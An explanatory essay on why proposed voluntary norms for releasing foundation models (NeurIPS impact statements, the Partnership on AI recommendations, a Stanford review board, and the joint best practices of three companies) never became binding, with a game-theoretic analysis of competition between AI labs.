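# Why voluntary norms for releasing foundation models, proposed in 2020–2022, never became binding

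## What the release proposals of 2020–2022 asked for

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as text from the internet, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is the usual example. It can summarise a document, translate a sentence or answer a question, depending on what the user types. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), told a Stanford Engineering podcast that they chose the word "foundation" because people build other products and models on top of these ones.

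Once a foundation model exists, its developer has to decide who else may have it. Between 2020 and 2022, a conference, a multi-stakeholder body, a university centre and a group of three companies each proposed norms, or shared expectations about what a developer should do, for that decision or for the research behind it. None became a rule that developers had to follow before releasing a model. Observers have blamed missing enforcement, competition, antitrust law, the field's commitment to open science, distrust of the leading companies, and the speed with which others could build equivalent models. Testing these explanations requires knowing what the proposals asked and of whom, because a norm about conference papers can fail for different reasons than a norm about commercial products.

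### What a developer can release

Release, in the broad sense, means making a model or any part of it available outside the developer. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), sort these parts into direct and indirect assets. Direct assets let an outsider use the existing model. At the restrictive end, the developer runs a test for the outsider and returns the results. An application programming interface (API) gives more access by letting the outsider send queries to the developer's servers and get the model's answers. A copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, gives more access still. Indirect assets help an outsider build their own model. They include the training code, the training data, the computing power to use them, and a paper describing the method. Under this definition, publishing a paper counts as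 a release, though a paper seldom contains enough detail for anyone to rebuild the model.

A developer that offers a model only through an API keeps the only copy, and can log what people do, limit how fast they do it, and cut someone off. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, modify it or pass it on without the developer knowing. They can also weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies. Vetting recipients first does not fully prevent the weights from spreading, because an approved user can send them to someone else, as Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only on its own servers in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later.

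### The GPT-2 precedent

The argument over release norms began with an earlier and much smaller language model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to publish it in full. The company released a technical paper and a small version with about 124 million parameters. It withheld the full-size weights, the training data and the training code, citing the danger that people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called this an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the result anyway, but hoped to give the field time for a discussion. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual for a community that normally shares its trained models, and reported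 a mostly negative reaction from academic language researchers.

OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" only in May 2019, MIT Technology Review reported, when it revised its original stance and published a second version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters. It planned to release successively larger versions, with time between them to look for harm, while selected research partners studied the bigger ones. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August and the full model in November, nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the previous version. The small difference made OpenAI more comfortable releasing the full model. Other developers had already released larger models,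 and OpenAI finished the sequence mainly to give the field one complete test case.

OpenAI did all this voluntarily, and other developers had no obligation to follow. By August 2019, however, OpenAI could name several groups that had similarly held back their largest models, including the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, and the start-up AI21 Labs. OpenAI also took its experience to the Partnership on AI, a multi-stakeholder organisation whose partners include AI companies and research bodies. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, the two were exploring staged release and internal review as general practices for the field. That work led to the second of the four proposals, while the first came from a conference.

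### Two proposals about research papers

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and publishing there matters a good deal to a researcher's career. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The programme chairs also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. They used this right, though rarely. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, mentions four such rejections, made after ethics advisers had reviewed the papers.

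*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers, and 25 per cent of theory papers, effectively opted out. The rules allowed this, since authors who thought the question did not apply could simply say so. Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harms. Some did take the exercise seriously, and the longest statement by far, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

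To present the GPT-3 paper at NeurIPS, OpenAI had to write about the model's possible harms. The conference could reject the paper, but it had no authority over the model, which OpenAI offered through an API on its own terms.

The separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 new chairs replaced it with a checklist, saying that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included a question on whether the authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts. It was still in use in 2026. *When to Trust a PFN*, a November 2026 paper on foundation models for tabular data, includes a completed checklist, with "N/A" as the answer to the items on research ethics approval and on the use of language models.

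The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on 6 May 2021 after two years of workshops and consultations, made six recommendations to three audiences. It recommended that individual researchers disclose more in their papers, including the likely consequences of the work and the computing power it took, and make discussing consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change, and commend people who point harms out. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have engaged with the consequences, and set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that seem dangerous to publish.

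The last two recommendations deliberately separated the reviewers' role from the expert panel's. If reviewers could reject a paper because of the risks its author listed, authors would learn to list fewer. So ordinary reviewers would judge only how well the author had thought about harm, and the expert panel would judge the harm itself. The panel could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code access limited to vetted people, but the journal or conference would still make the decision.

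The Partnership focused its proposal on the moment of publication, which it defined to include blog posts and open-source code, and explicitly left "responsible product deployment" to further work. It also raised the idea of an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that could be misused, but only encouraged the field to explore it.

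The Partnership on AI meant the white paper to be a first version and asked for feedback to shape later ones. As of September 2026, its project page still presented the 2021 paper as the project's result and described the accompanying resources as "works-in-progress". Some conferences now ask the kind of question the Partnership wanted them to ask. But NeurIPS introduced its statement and checklist before the white paper came out, so the Partnership can hardly take credit for them.

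### Stanford's review board

Both of these proposals worked through academic publishing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a group of Stanford researchers, argued that norms for foundation models would have to become part of funding, model repositories and release practices as well as conference submissions. In May 2022, CRFM made a concrete suggestion.

By then developers had gone in different directions. On 17 May 2022 Liang and colleagues described the spread:

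| Developer | Policy in May 2022 |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience | Broadly open release |
| OpenAI | Staged release; API access for the general public |
| Microsoft | API access for a restricted set of academic researchers |
| Google, DeepMind | Papers only, for their largest models |

The open group included volunteers from EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, and BigScience, an international project led by the company Hugging Face, as well as one of the world's largest technology companies. Solaiman looked at releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and limited releases had become more common since GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies, while models under six billion parameters tended to be open.

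Liang and colleagues objected to each foundation model developer setting its release policy alone, partly because one careless release could hurt everybody and partly because developers were separately rediscovering the same harms. They proposed a foundation models review board with members from universities, industry and civil society, but did not expect developers to agree on one policy. They used "release" to mean only giving outside researchers access to models, data or code, and expressly excluded products and tests with ordinary users.

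The board would have worked like a small grant committee. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share and what research it thought most urgent. A researcher would submit two or three pages setting out a project's aims, the kind of access it needed, and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the application, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision and could go against the recommendation, but the wider community would know if it did. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would develop from a series of such cases, much as case law does, instead of being written in advance.

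The board was largely a way to open up the closed laboratories under controlled conditions, and it would have done much less to slow down the open ones. It would have given researchers a way to request access to Google's PaLM, for example, but they would not have needed it for models that EleutherAI had already posted online.

CRFM almost certainly never set the board up. Nobody seems to have announced that the idea had been dropped, so this conclusion rests on what the centre and its staff later said and did. Six weeks after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022) mentioned it but described the centre as "currently focused" on benchmarking, or systematically testing models. (Stanford HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI and includes CRFM.) In early 2023 Liang told the podcast No Priors that the centre was developing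 norms "starting with transparency", and did not mention the board. CRFM did name a five-member advisory board that December, but according to Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), it was to advise on a project measuring how much developers disclose.

A lack of mentions is weak evidence that the board was never set up. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) is stronger evidence, because it lists the board among "related proposals", as something that CRFM "has proposed". Liang and Bommasani both co-wrote that paper and would have known if the board existed. It could have started later, but there is no sign that it did.

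### The companies' best practices

On 2 June 2022, two weeks after the Stanford post, three companies that sold access to language models issued joint recommendations to any organisation developing or deploying such models. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, called on providers to publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and to build systems to enforce them, for instance by filtering content, limiting the rate of use, or approving applications before they go live. It also recommended that providers evaluate their models, reduce harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses. Its other recommendations were to consult widely, share lessons about misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

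Most of the statement concerns what a company does after deciding to offer a model. It sets no test that a model must pass first, no waiting period and no outside review, and each provider would judge its own compliance. Liang discussed the statement on a podcast that June, and Stanford HAI's write-up highlights three questions the companies had left open: who decides what counts as misuse, who is responsible when a model causes harm, and what legal infrastructure is likely to develop around the technology.

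Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supporting quotations that called the practices an important or thoughtful step, or welcomed the effort, but none of the three committed to following the practices. Liang also contributed a quotation, saying that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

The three companies wrote that they expected the recommendations "to change significantly over time". In August 2026 the page still called them preliminary, named the same three companies as authors, and carried the same principles as the OpenAI document of June 2022. Some of the recommended practices did become common. Longpre and colleagues found that by 2024 the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited a range of harmful uses, and that companies suspended accounts for breaking them. They also complained that these terms were getting in the way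 of independent safety research. It is unclear how much the joint statement contributed to these practices, since a company that sells API access has its own reasons to keep spammers off its servers.

In June 2023, a year after the companies' statement, Stanford HAI (2023) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, that there was "no well-developed understanding" of how self-regulation and regulation would deal with the risks of foundation models.

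### What fell between the proposals

These proposals covered different acts, though people often mention them together as if each were an attempt at the same norm. Suppose that in the summer of 2022 a company trained a large language model, wrote a paper about it, let some academics study it, sold access through an API, and finally posted the weights for anyone to download. The NeurIPS checklist and the Partnership's recommendations would have applied to the paper. The Stanford board, had it existed, would have considered the academics' requests. The joint best practices would have covered the API.

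The company could not have taken back the last step, releasing the weights, and no proposal dealt with that step directly. The Partnership's came closest in its wording, since it counted open-source code as publication, but its review process was for conferences and journals to run, and a company can post weights without submitting anything to either. Liang and colleagues said that the general public should get access only after some time had passed and the model had met a safety standard, but they gave the board no part in that decision. The three companies hoped that their principles would be useful to developers who open-sourced their models, but they had based them on experience with APIs. Several of their measures, such as rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity, stop working once people run the model on their own machines.

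## What would have made a norm binding, and who could have enforced it

Nobody enforced the proposed release norms, but saying so comes close to restating that they never became binding. The lack of enforcement helps explain that outcome only if somebody could have enforced a release norm between 2020 and 2022 and had something definite to enforce.

A norm is binding if it meets four conditions. It specifies who must comply, so that no developer can assume it applies only to others. Its requirements are clear enough that two outsiders with the same facts would usually agree on whether a developer had met them. An outside body makes that judgement. Finally, a developer that breaches the norm faces consequences.

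NeurIPS already had binding rules in 2020, though on minor matters. Authors could answer their reviewers in a one-page PDF, and NeurIPS (2020) warned them that reviewers would be instructed to ignore the answer if it ran over a page or if the author had altered the template to fit more in. The author was clearly responsible for complying, anyone could check compliance, the reviewers judged it, and an author who broke the rule lost the chance to reply. None of the four release proposals tied such a clear duty to such a clear penalty.

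### The four proposals against the tests

| Proposal | Duty-holder | Checkable duty? | Outside judge? | Cost of a breach | Decisive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statement, 2020 | Authors of submitted papers | Including a statement, yes; its quality, no | Reviewers and programme chairs | No rejection for a poor statement alone | Could a paper be rejected "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Section"? "No." |
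| Partnership on AI white paper, 2021 | Researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals | In part, such as reporting computing power | Only if a conference or journal took on the job | None | "encourage authors to voluntarily include additional information" |
| Review board of Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Developers that chose to take part | Yes: did the developer follow the advice? | The board, but only as an adviser | Publicity | "the foundation model developer makes a final decision" |
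| Joint best practices from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, 2022 | Any organisation developing or deploying large language models | In part, such as publishing rules for users | No | None | "in hopes that other LLM providers may learn from and adopt them" |

NeurIPS came closest to making a norm binding. Reviewers could easily check whether a paper had an impact statement, but the statement could be almost empty. The conference even supplied a sentence for theoretical papers, saying that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Its power to enforce came from a separate clause in the call for papers, quoted in Ofer's LessWrong post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*, which said that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations". The chairs could therefore reject a paper because the research was unethical, but not just because its impact statement was poor. *Examining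 Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) dates this power to 2021, but the clause was already in the 2020 call for papers, and the chairs rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year.

The Partnership on AI had no power to require anything. People from many of its member organisations contributed to the white paper, but it carried a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the view of any specific member. A company could therefore help write the recommendations without endorsing or following them.

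The Stanford board's only sanction would have been publicity for a developer that went against its advice. Yet Liang and colleagues let the board decide whether to make proposals, reviews and decisions public, though they recommended openness unless there was a compelling reason for confidentiality. Developers could also have avoided this publicity by never joining, since they would then have received no advice to go against. The plan did not oblige anyone to join or to offer a particular model for study.

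The joint statement did not clearly bind even its three authors. They were "recommending" principles, and they set no date for themselves or anyone else to put those principles into practice.

### Was the weakness deliberate?

In the Stanford case it almost certainly was. Liang and colleagues wrote that the board would need "strong incentives for all stakeholders to participate", and then listed what a developer would gain. It would get feedback from a body it trusted and a structured way to ask outside researchers for help, and it would no longer be solely responsible for setting release standards. The passage includes no penalty for staying out, and it is hard to see who could have imposed one. Google, for example, could have kept publishing papers about its largest models without releasing them, and the board could have overruled Google only if Google had given it that power.

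The same worry shaped the board's membership. Liang and colleagues thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but they feared that a board without any "might be less effective in producing action and could become untethered to reality". They sought comments on a draft from people inside the companies, including Jeff Dean of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Leaving the final decision with the developer seems to have been a concession to get such companies to take part. We don't know whether any of them would have joined even on those terms, because CRFM appears never to have set up the board.

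Still, the need to attract developers does not explain every gap. A developer could have kept its veto and promised to answer each recommendation in writing within a month, which would have been a very small burden. Such a promise seems to be missing because the proposal was an incomplete first sketch. Liang and colleagues said that many details remained open and that they wanted to start small.

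Another reason for keeping penalties light came from the conferences, where authors might hide risks for fear of rejection. The Partnership on AI had separated its two kinds of review to avoid this, and the 2021 NeurIPS programme chairs took the same view. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, promised to tell reviewers that authors should be "rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about limitations and potential harms. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, described ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Liang was a programme chair that year and co-wrote both posts. The board proposal, which came five months after the 2021 conference, names the NeurIPS ethics review as an experience to build on and is also advisory.

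This reasoning is sound for a duty to disclose risks, because an author can keep quiet about risks that the reviewer does not know about, but it is much weaker for a duty about release. Everybody can see whether a company has posted a model's weights, so a penalty for posting them too early would not teach companies to hide it. People who had learned to design rules for candour in papers were now designing rules for releasing models, and they may have carried over more caution about penalties than the new problem required.

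### Conferences

Conferences have considerable power over researchers. Formal publication leads to jobs, tenure and grants, as the Partnership on AI pointed out when explaining why it addressed conferences and journals. This power also extended to companies. Ashurst and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author affiliated with Google, and nearly 39 per cent had an author from industry.

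NeurIPS used its power sparingly, but a poor impact statement did have consequences for a handful of papers in 2020. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported that the conference recruited 22 ethics reviewers that year. They looked only at papers that had strong technical reviews and that an ordinary reviewer had flagged. Of more than 9,400 submissions, 13 met both conditions. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets.

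Ashurst and colleagues blame incentives for the thin broader impact statements that researchers wrote. The statements were mandatory, but the requirement set no standard of quality and gave authors few reasons to do more than the minimum. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), a survey of researchers, found that just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on the statement. Some respondents found the exercise speculative because their theoretical work was so far from any practical use. Others saw the requirement as a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously.

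The switch from a compulsory statement to a checklist in 2021 is the closest thing to an experiment on whether compulsion mattered. Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors that answering "no" to some questions was fine and not grounds for rejection. Any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, which they raised from eight pages to nine. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers and found a discussion of societal impact in only 32.9 per cent. The year before, every paper had a statement, and about 90 per cent of the statements made at least some attempt to address societal impact.

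The two figures are not perfectly comparable. Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", so they could have missed discussions that used other words, although a check of a dozen rejected papers from their search found none. Many of the 2020 statements were also perfunctory. But the drop is far too large for the method to explain, and it suggests that even a weakly enforced requirement got many authors to write something they would otherwise have left out.

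It did not get authors to do much about the harms. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 discussions. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 11 per cent of them and had carried one out in 2.2 per cent. They often attributed the danger to malicious users or biased data, which placed the responsibility on others.

NeurIPS meanwhile expanded its ethics review. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 and gave them every flagged paper, whatever its technical merit. Bengio and colleagues reported the results:

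- Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions.
- The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors deal with an ethical problem, and all eight authors or teams did enough to get in.
- The chairs rejected one paper in the main track on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

The reviewers' inconsistency was a more serious problem than their leniency. For an experiment on the reliability of peer review, NeurIPS had two independent committees assess the same 882 papers. One committee or the other flagged 42 of them for ethics review, but both flagged only three. Ethics reviewers also often disagreed about whether a paper had an ethical problem and whether its authors had dealt with it. Some ordinary reviewers flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. Late in the process, the chairs had to search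 the submissions by keyword for problems everyone had missed, such as the use of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

This matters for the second test because if two competent committees cannot agree on which papers raise an ethical concern, an author cannot know in advance what the duty is, and a harsher penalty would have fallen more or less at random. The Partnership on AI compared the field with stem-cell research, where journals writing ethical guidelines could follow an international society of stem-cell scientists. AI had no such consensus. The Partnership suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, somewhat like laboratory biosafety levels, but offered only a list of factors to consider.

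A conference also loses control over a paper once it has rejected it. Flagging itself lasted at NeurIPS, where the number of flagged papers grew to 474 in 2022 and 502 in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023). ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews, so it is possible to see what authors do next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers had flagged and that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. In the next public version, authors had made no visible change in response to the concern in 217 cases and had mainly changed the wording in 153. They had altered their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17 per cent, for instance by removing personal identifiers or changing who could get the data.

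Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. They could not count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, so the study may understate the effect of flags. Their main recommendation is to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. NeurIPS had a similar rule in 2020 that required authors to declare a previous rejection and summarise the reasons for it, but reviewers saw this only if the senior organisers chose to share it.

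NeurIPS could not have enforced a release norm because developers did not need its approval to release a model. It let authors post preprints during review. OpenAI opened its API for GPT-3 in June 2020, four months before the final versions of accepted papers were due. If NeurIPS had rejected the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI would have lost one of that year's best paper awards but kept its customers. A company could also skip peer review entirely, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-2 on its website.

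The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which grew out of two consultation meetings with the Partnership on AI, discussed the worry that publication norms would create a "black market" for AI research. Developers of large models did not need one, because they could already publish in respectable places that no reviewer controlled.

### Hosting platforms and the case of GPT-4chan

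By 2022, many developers who released models for download put the files on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Unlike a conference, a platform like this can restrict the model itself, by taking files down or limiting who gets them. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, listed several such measures, including codes of conduct backed by the loss of access, compulsory user accounts, and letting the community flag harmful content. But a platform cannot restrict a model that the developer offers only through its own API, and a developer whose files it removes can post them somewhere else.

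A release in June 2022 tested whether a platform or the field's disapproval could enforce a norm. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on more than three million threads from the website 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, which is full of racist and sexist abuse. He used the model to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without revealing that a bot had written them, and he put it on Hugging Face for others to download. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads.

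Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had proposed the Stanford review board weeks before, organised a public statement condemning Kilcher. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the chief executive of Cohere, a managing director at Meta AI, the prominent researcher Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. So people from rival companies could agree on a public judgement within weeks, without a board or a procedure.

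Their agreement was narrow, however. They conceded at the outset that the field lacked norms for developing and deploying such models, and they accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They criticized Kilcher for deploying the bot deceptively, but took no position on when a developer may publish a model's weights. That omission must have made the statement easier to sign, because the signatories included staff of Meta and DeepMind, whose release policies differed widely, and a statement about weights would have divided them.

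The episode mainly damaged Kilcher's reputation, though he also lost Hugging Face as a place to distribute the model. The signatories called only for censure. He described the episode as a prank. By the time anyone objected, the messages were already on 4chan, and anyone who had downloaded the model still had it. He was also an easy target because he was an individual and hardly anyone in the field wanted to defend his conduct.

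Criticism could also change what a large company did. Later in 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model, with a public demonstration. Solaiman notes that Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days, after people pointed out risks such as its use to generate disinformation. Criticism can work quickly when the developer can switch the system off, but it comes too late once people have downloaded the weights, and a norm mattered most for releases of that kind.

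### Licences with use restrictions

Some developers who published weights tried to govern them by contract. BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, and Runway and Stability AI did the same with Stable Diffusion. A RAIL lets people use a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. The model's owner also owns the licence, and it is up to the owner to enforce it.

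On paper, this arrangement passes all four tests. The user has the duty, the licence sets out the restrictions, a court can decide whether the user has breached them, and a user who loses in court faces a penalty. But as Solaiman explains, the owner of a downloadable model cannot fully monitor what people do with it, and legal action takes time and money. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, seems poorly suited to suing anonymous users in several countries.

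Even a perfectly enforced RAIL would have put the duty on the wrong party, because it binds the people who receive a model, and only after the developer has decided to release it to them. No clause in BLOOM's licence could have required BigScience to test the model for longer or to withhold the weights. Licences were probably the most legally serious instrument that the open developers adopted in this period, but they left the decision to release with the developers.

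### Funders, cloud providers and governments

Stanford itself had a review that researchers could not ignore. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a panel that examines proposed AI projects for their risks to society. Researchers must complete the review before receiving a grant from one of the university's AI funding programmes. The timing was part of the argument for the review, because conference requirements are "only enforced at the end of the research process", when researchers have already settled on their data and models.

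Liang and colleagues cited this panel as a precedent for their board. Their board would also have conducted reviews, but it could not have withheld funding, because CRFM had no grants that Google or OpenAI needed. The same limit applies to institutional review boards, the committees that check research on human subjects in the United States. The Partnership on AI described them as a mechanism for federally funded research, and a company that trains a model with its own money has no grant to lose. A condition on funding could have worked for academic and non-profit developers, but the Partnership largely left the funding stage out of its white paper.

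Training a foundation model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and nearly every developer needed cloud providers to supply it. A provider could in principle have refused to rent computing power to customers who released models carelessly, but none of the four proposals gave providers this role. The role would have been awkward for Google and Microsoft, which sold cloud computing and also built foundation models, because they would have been judging their own competitors.

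Governments could have made any of these measures compulsory, and statutes with penalties did come later. At the time, in Solaiman's account, the field had no standards body for responsible release and no default convener for discussions about it. Solaiman thought regulation could require documentation and, for high-risk systems, audits, but added that nobody can enforce responsible release without first defining it.

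Enforcement was missing partly because the norms had not established a duty to enforce, a problem that finding a willing enforcer would not have solved. Liang and colleagues wanted a model to pass "a certain safety standard" before the general public got access, but no such standard existed, and they did not try to write one. They argued that the field should first settle how to decide. A government that wanted to punish irresponsible releases in 2021 would have had to create the offence itself.

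### A board like the one for biology

Without a written standard, experts can judge cases as they arise. The Partnership on AI's model for this was the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has advised on whether to publish particular studies. The board was set up after the 11 September and anthrax attacks of 2001. The Partnership hoped that the AI field would consider something similar without waiting for a comparable shock.

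But it doubted that such a board would have much force. The board would be a national body for an international field, so other countries would need their own. It was also unclear whether anyone would obey it. The biosecurity board had once recommended redacting parts of research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. The researchers then submitted a revised manuscript and the board reversed its recommendation, so nobody found out whether the researchers and the journals would have followed the original advice.

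Conditions for a binding norm were also more favourable in biology than they would have been in AI. The biosecurity board advises a government that pays for much of the relevant research, and biologists depend on journals to publish it. A board for AI would have advised companies that funded their own work and could release it immediately on their own websites.

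## Competition between labs as a collective action problem

Nobody outside a company could make it delay releasing a model, but companies could still have chosen to wait. A common explanation for why they did not is that each feared losing ground to competitors who carried on. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. In their 2022 proposal for a review board, Liang and colleagues cited the paper for the claim that organisations underinvest in responsible AI because of "strong economic incentives to move quickly". They hoped that more collaboration and transparency would help.

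### The argument step by step

Askell and colleagues count a company as developing AI responsibly if it keeps the risk of harm tolerable. This can mean testing a system, studying its likely social effects, and delaying its release until there is good evidence that it is safe. Their argument for why companies will do too little of this has five steps:

1. Caution takes time and money that a company could have spent on finishing sooner.
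2. Being first pays. The leader can win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and can secure scarce researchers, data and hardware before others do.
3. Each company can therefore improve its expected place in the race by cutting back on caution.
4. That worsens its rivals' expected places, so they have a reason to cut back too.
5. Once everyone has done so, the companies are in roughly the same places as before, but with riskier systems. All of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

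The last step makes this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each expects to gain by not holding back. This step also has the least support. Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies wanted risk levels closer to what is best for society, but their evidence was general. Companies had set up safety and ethics teams, signed statements of principle, and in some cases called for regulation.

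Companies in other industries are also tempted to neglect safety to release products sooner, but they mostly don't. Drug companies, for example, profit from reaching the market early, but regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI because customers could not easily tell how safe a system was, much of the harm would fall on people who had never bought it, and few rules applied specifically to AI.

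They also qualified the claim that being first is an advantage. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until regulations are clearer. Some of the business research they cite finds that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. They therefore presented the paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios", in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage, rather than as a prediction. If that advantage is weak or absent, companies have much less reason to rush.

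### A game with two labs

Askell and colleagues analyse the problem as a game between two companies, with letters for the payoffs. Suppose labs A and B have trained similar models, and each must either release its model now or hold it back for more testing. Here, numbers replace the letters to make the game easier to follow. They represent how good each outcome is for a lab, counting profit, reputation and anything else it cares about.

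| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by releasing. So whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

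Lab A does better by releasing even if it is certain that lab B will hold back. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and releasing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Releasing is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever the value of *p*.

Now suppose somebody fines any lab that releases early. A fine of exactly 1 would make the two choices equally good, and a larger one would make holding back better whatever the other lab did. With a fine of 1.5, A would get 2.5 by releasing alone and 0.5 by releasing alongside B, so it would hold back in both cases. The same is true of B, so both labs would get 3 and neither would pay the fine. Labs with these payoffs should therefore favor a fine that applies to both.

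Askell and colleagues mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear power industry's own inspection body. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions. No regulator backed any of the four release proposals.

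Because labs release models repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can partly substitute for a fine. A lab that releases early today may find that its rival never holds back again. With the payoffs above, A would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later round, because both labs would get 2 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is always better than even, A's expected losses are greater than its gain. But this works only if both labs agree on what counts as holding back. Askell and colleagues conceded that real agreements might be too unclear for a company to tell whether another had broken them. The release proposals had this problem, since none of them specified the safety standard that a model had to meet.

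### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is a lab's confidence that the other will cooperate, and each of the other four changes one of the game's payoffs.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects the other to hold back | Higher *p* |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is very valuable | Raises the 3 |
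| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs little | Raises the 1 |
| Low advantage | Releasing alone gains little | Lowers the 4 |
| Shared downside | Mutual release is bad for both labs | Lowers the 2 |

A's trust in B would matter if releasing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4. A would then do better to hold back whenever it was more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back too.

Labs had some basis for trusting one another between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) mentions active discussions with other companies that deployed language models, and the joint best practices followed three months later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends "costly signals", meaning promises or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down, but a company that ignored the joint best practices would have lost very little.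 OpenAI had made a more demanding promise in 2018, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, but rivals could learn nothing from that promise about OpenAI's next product.

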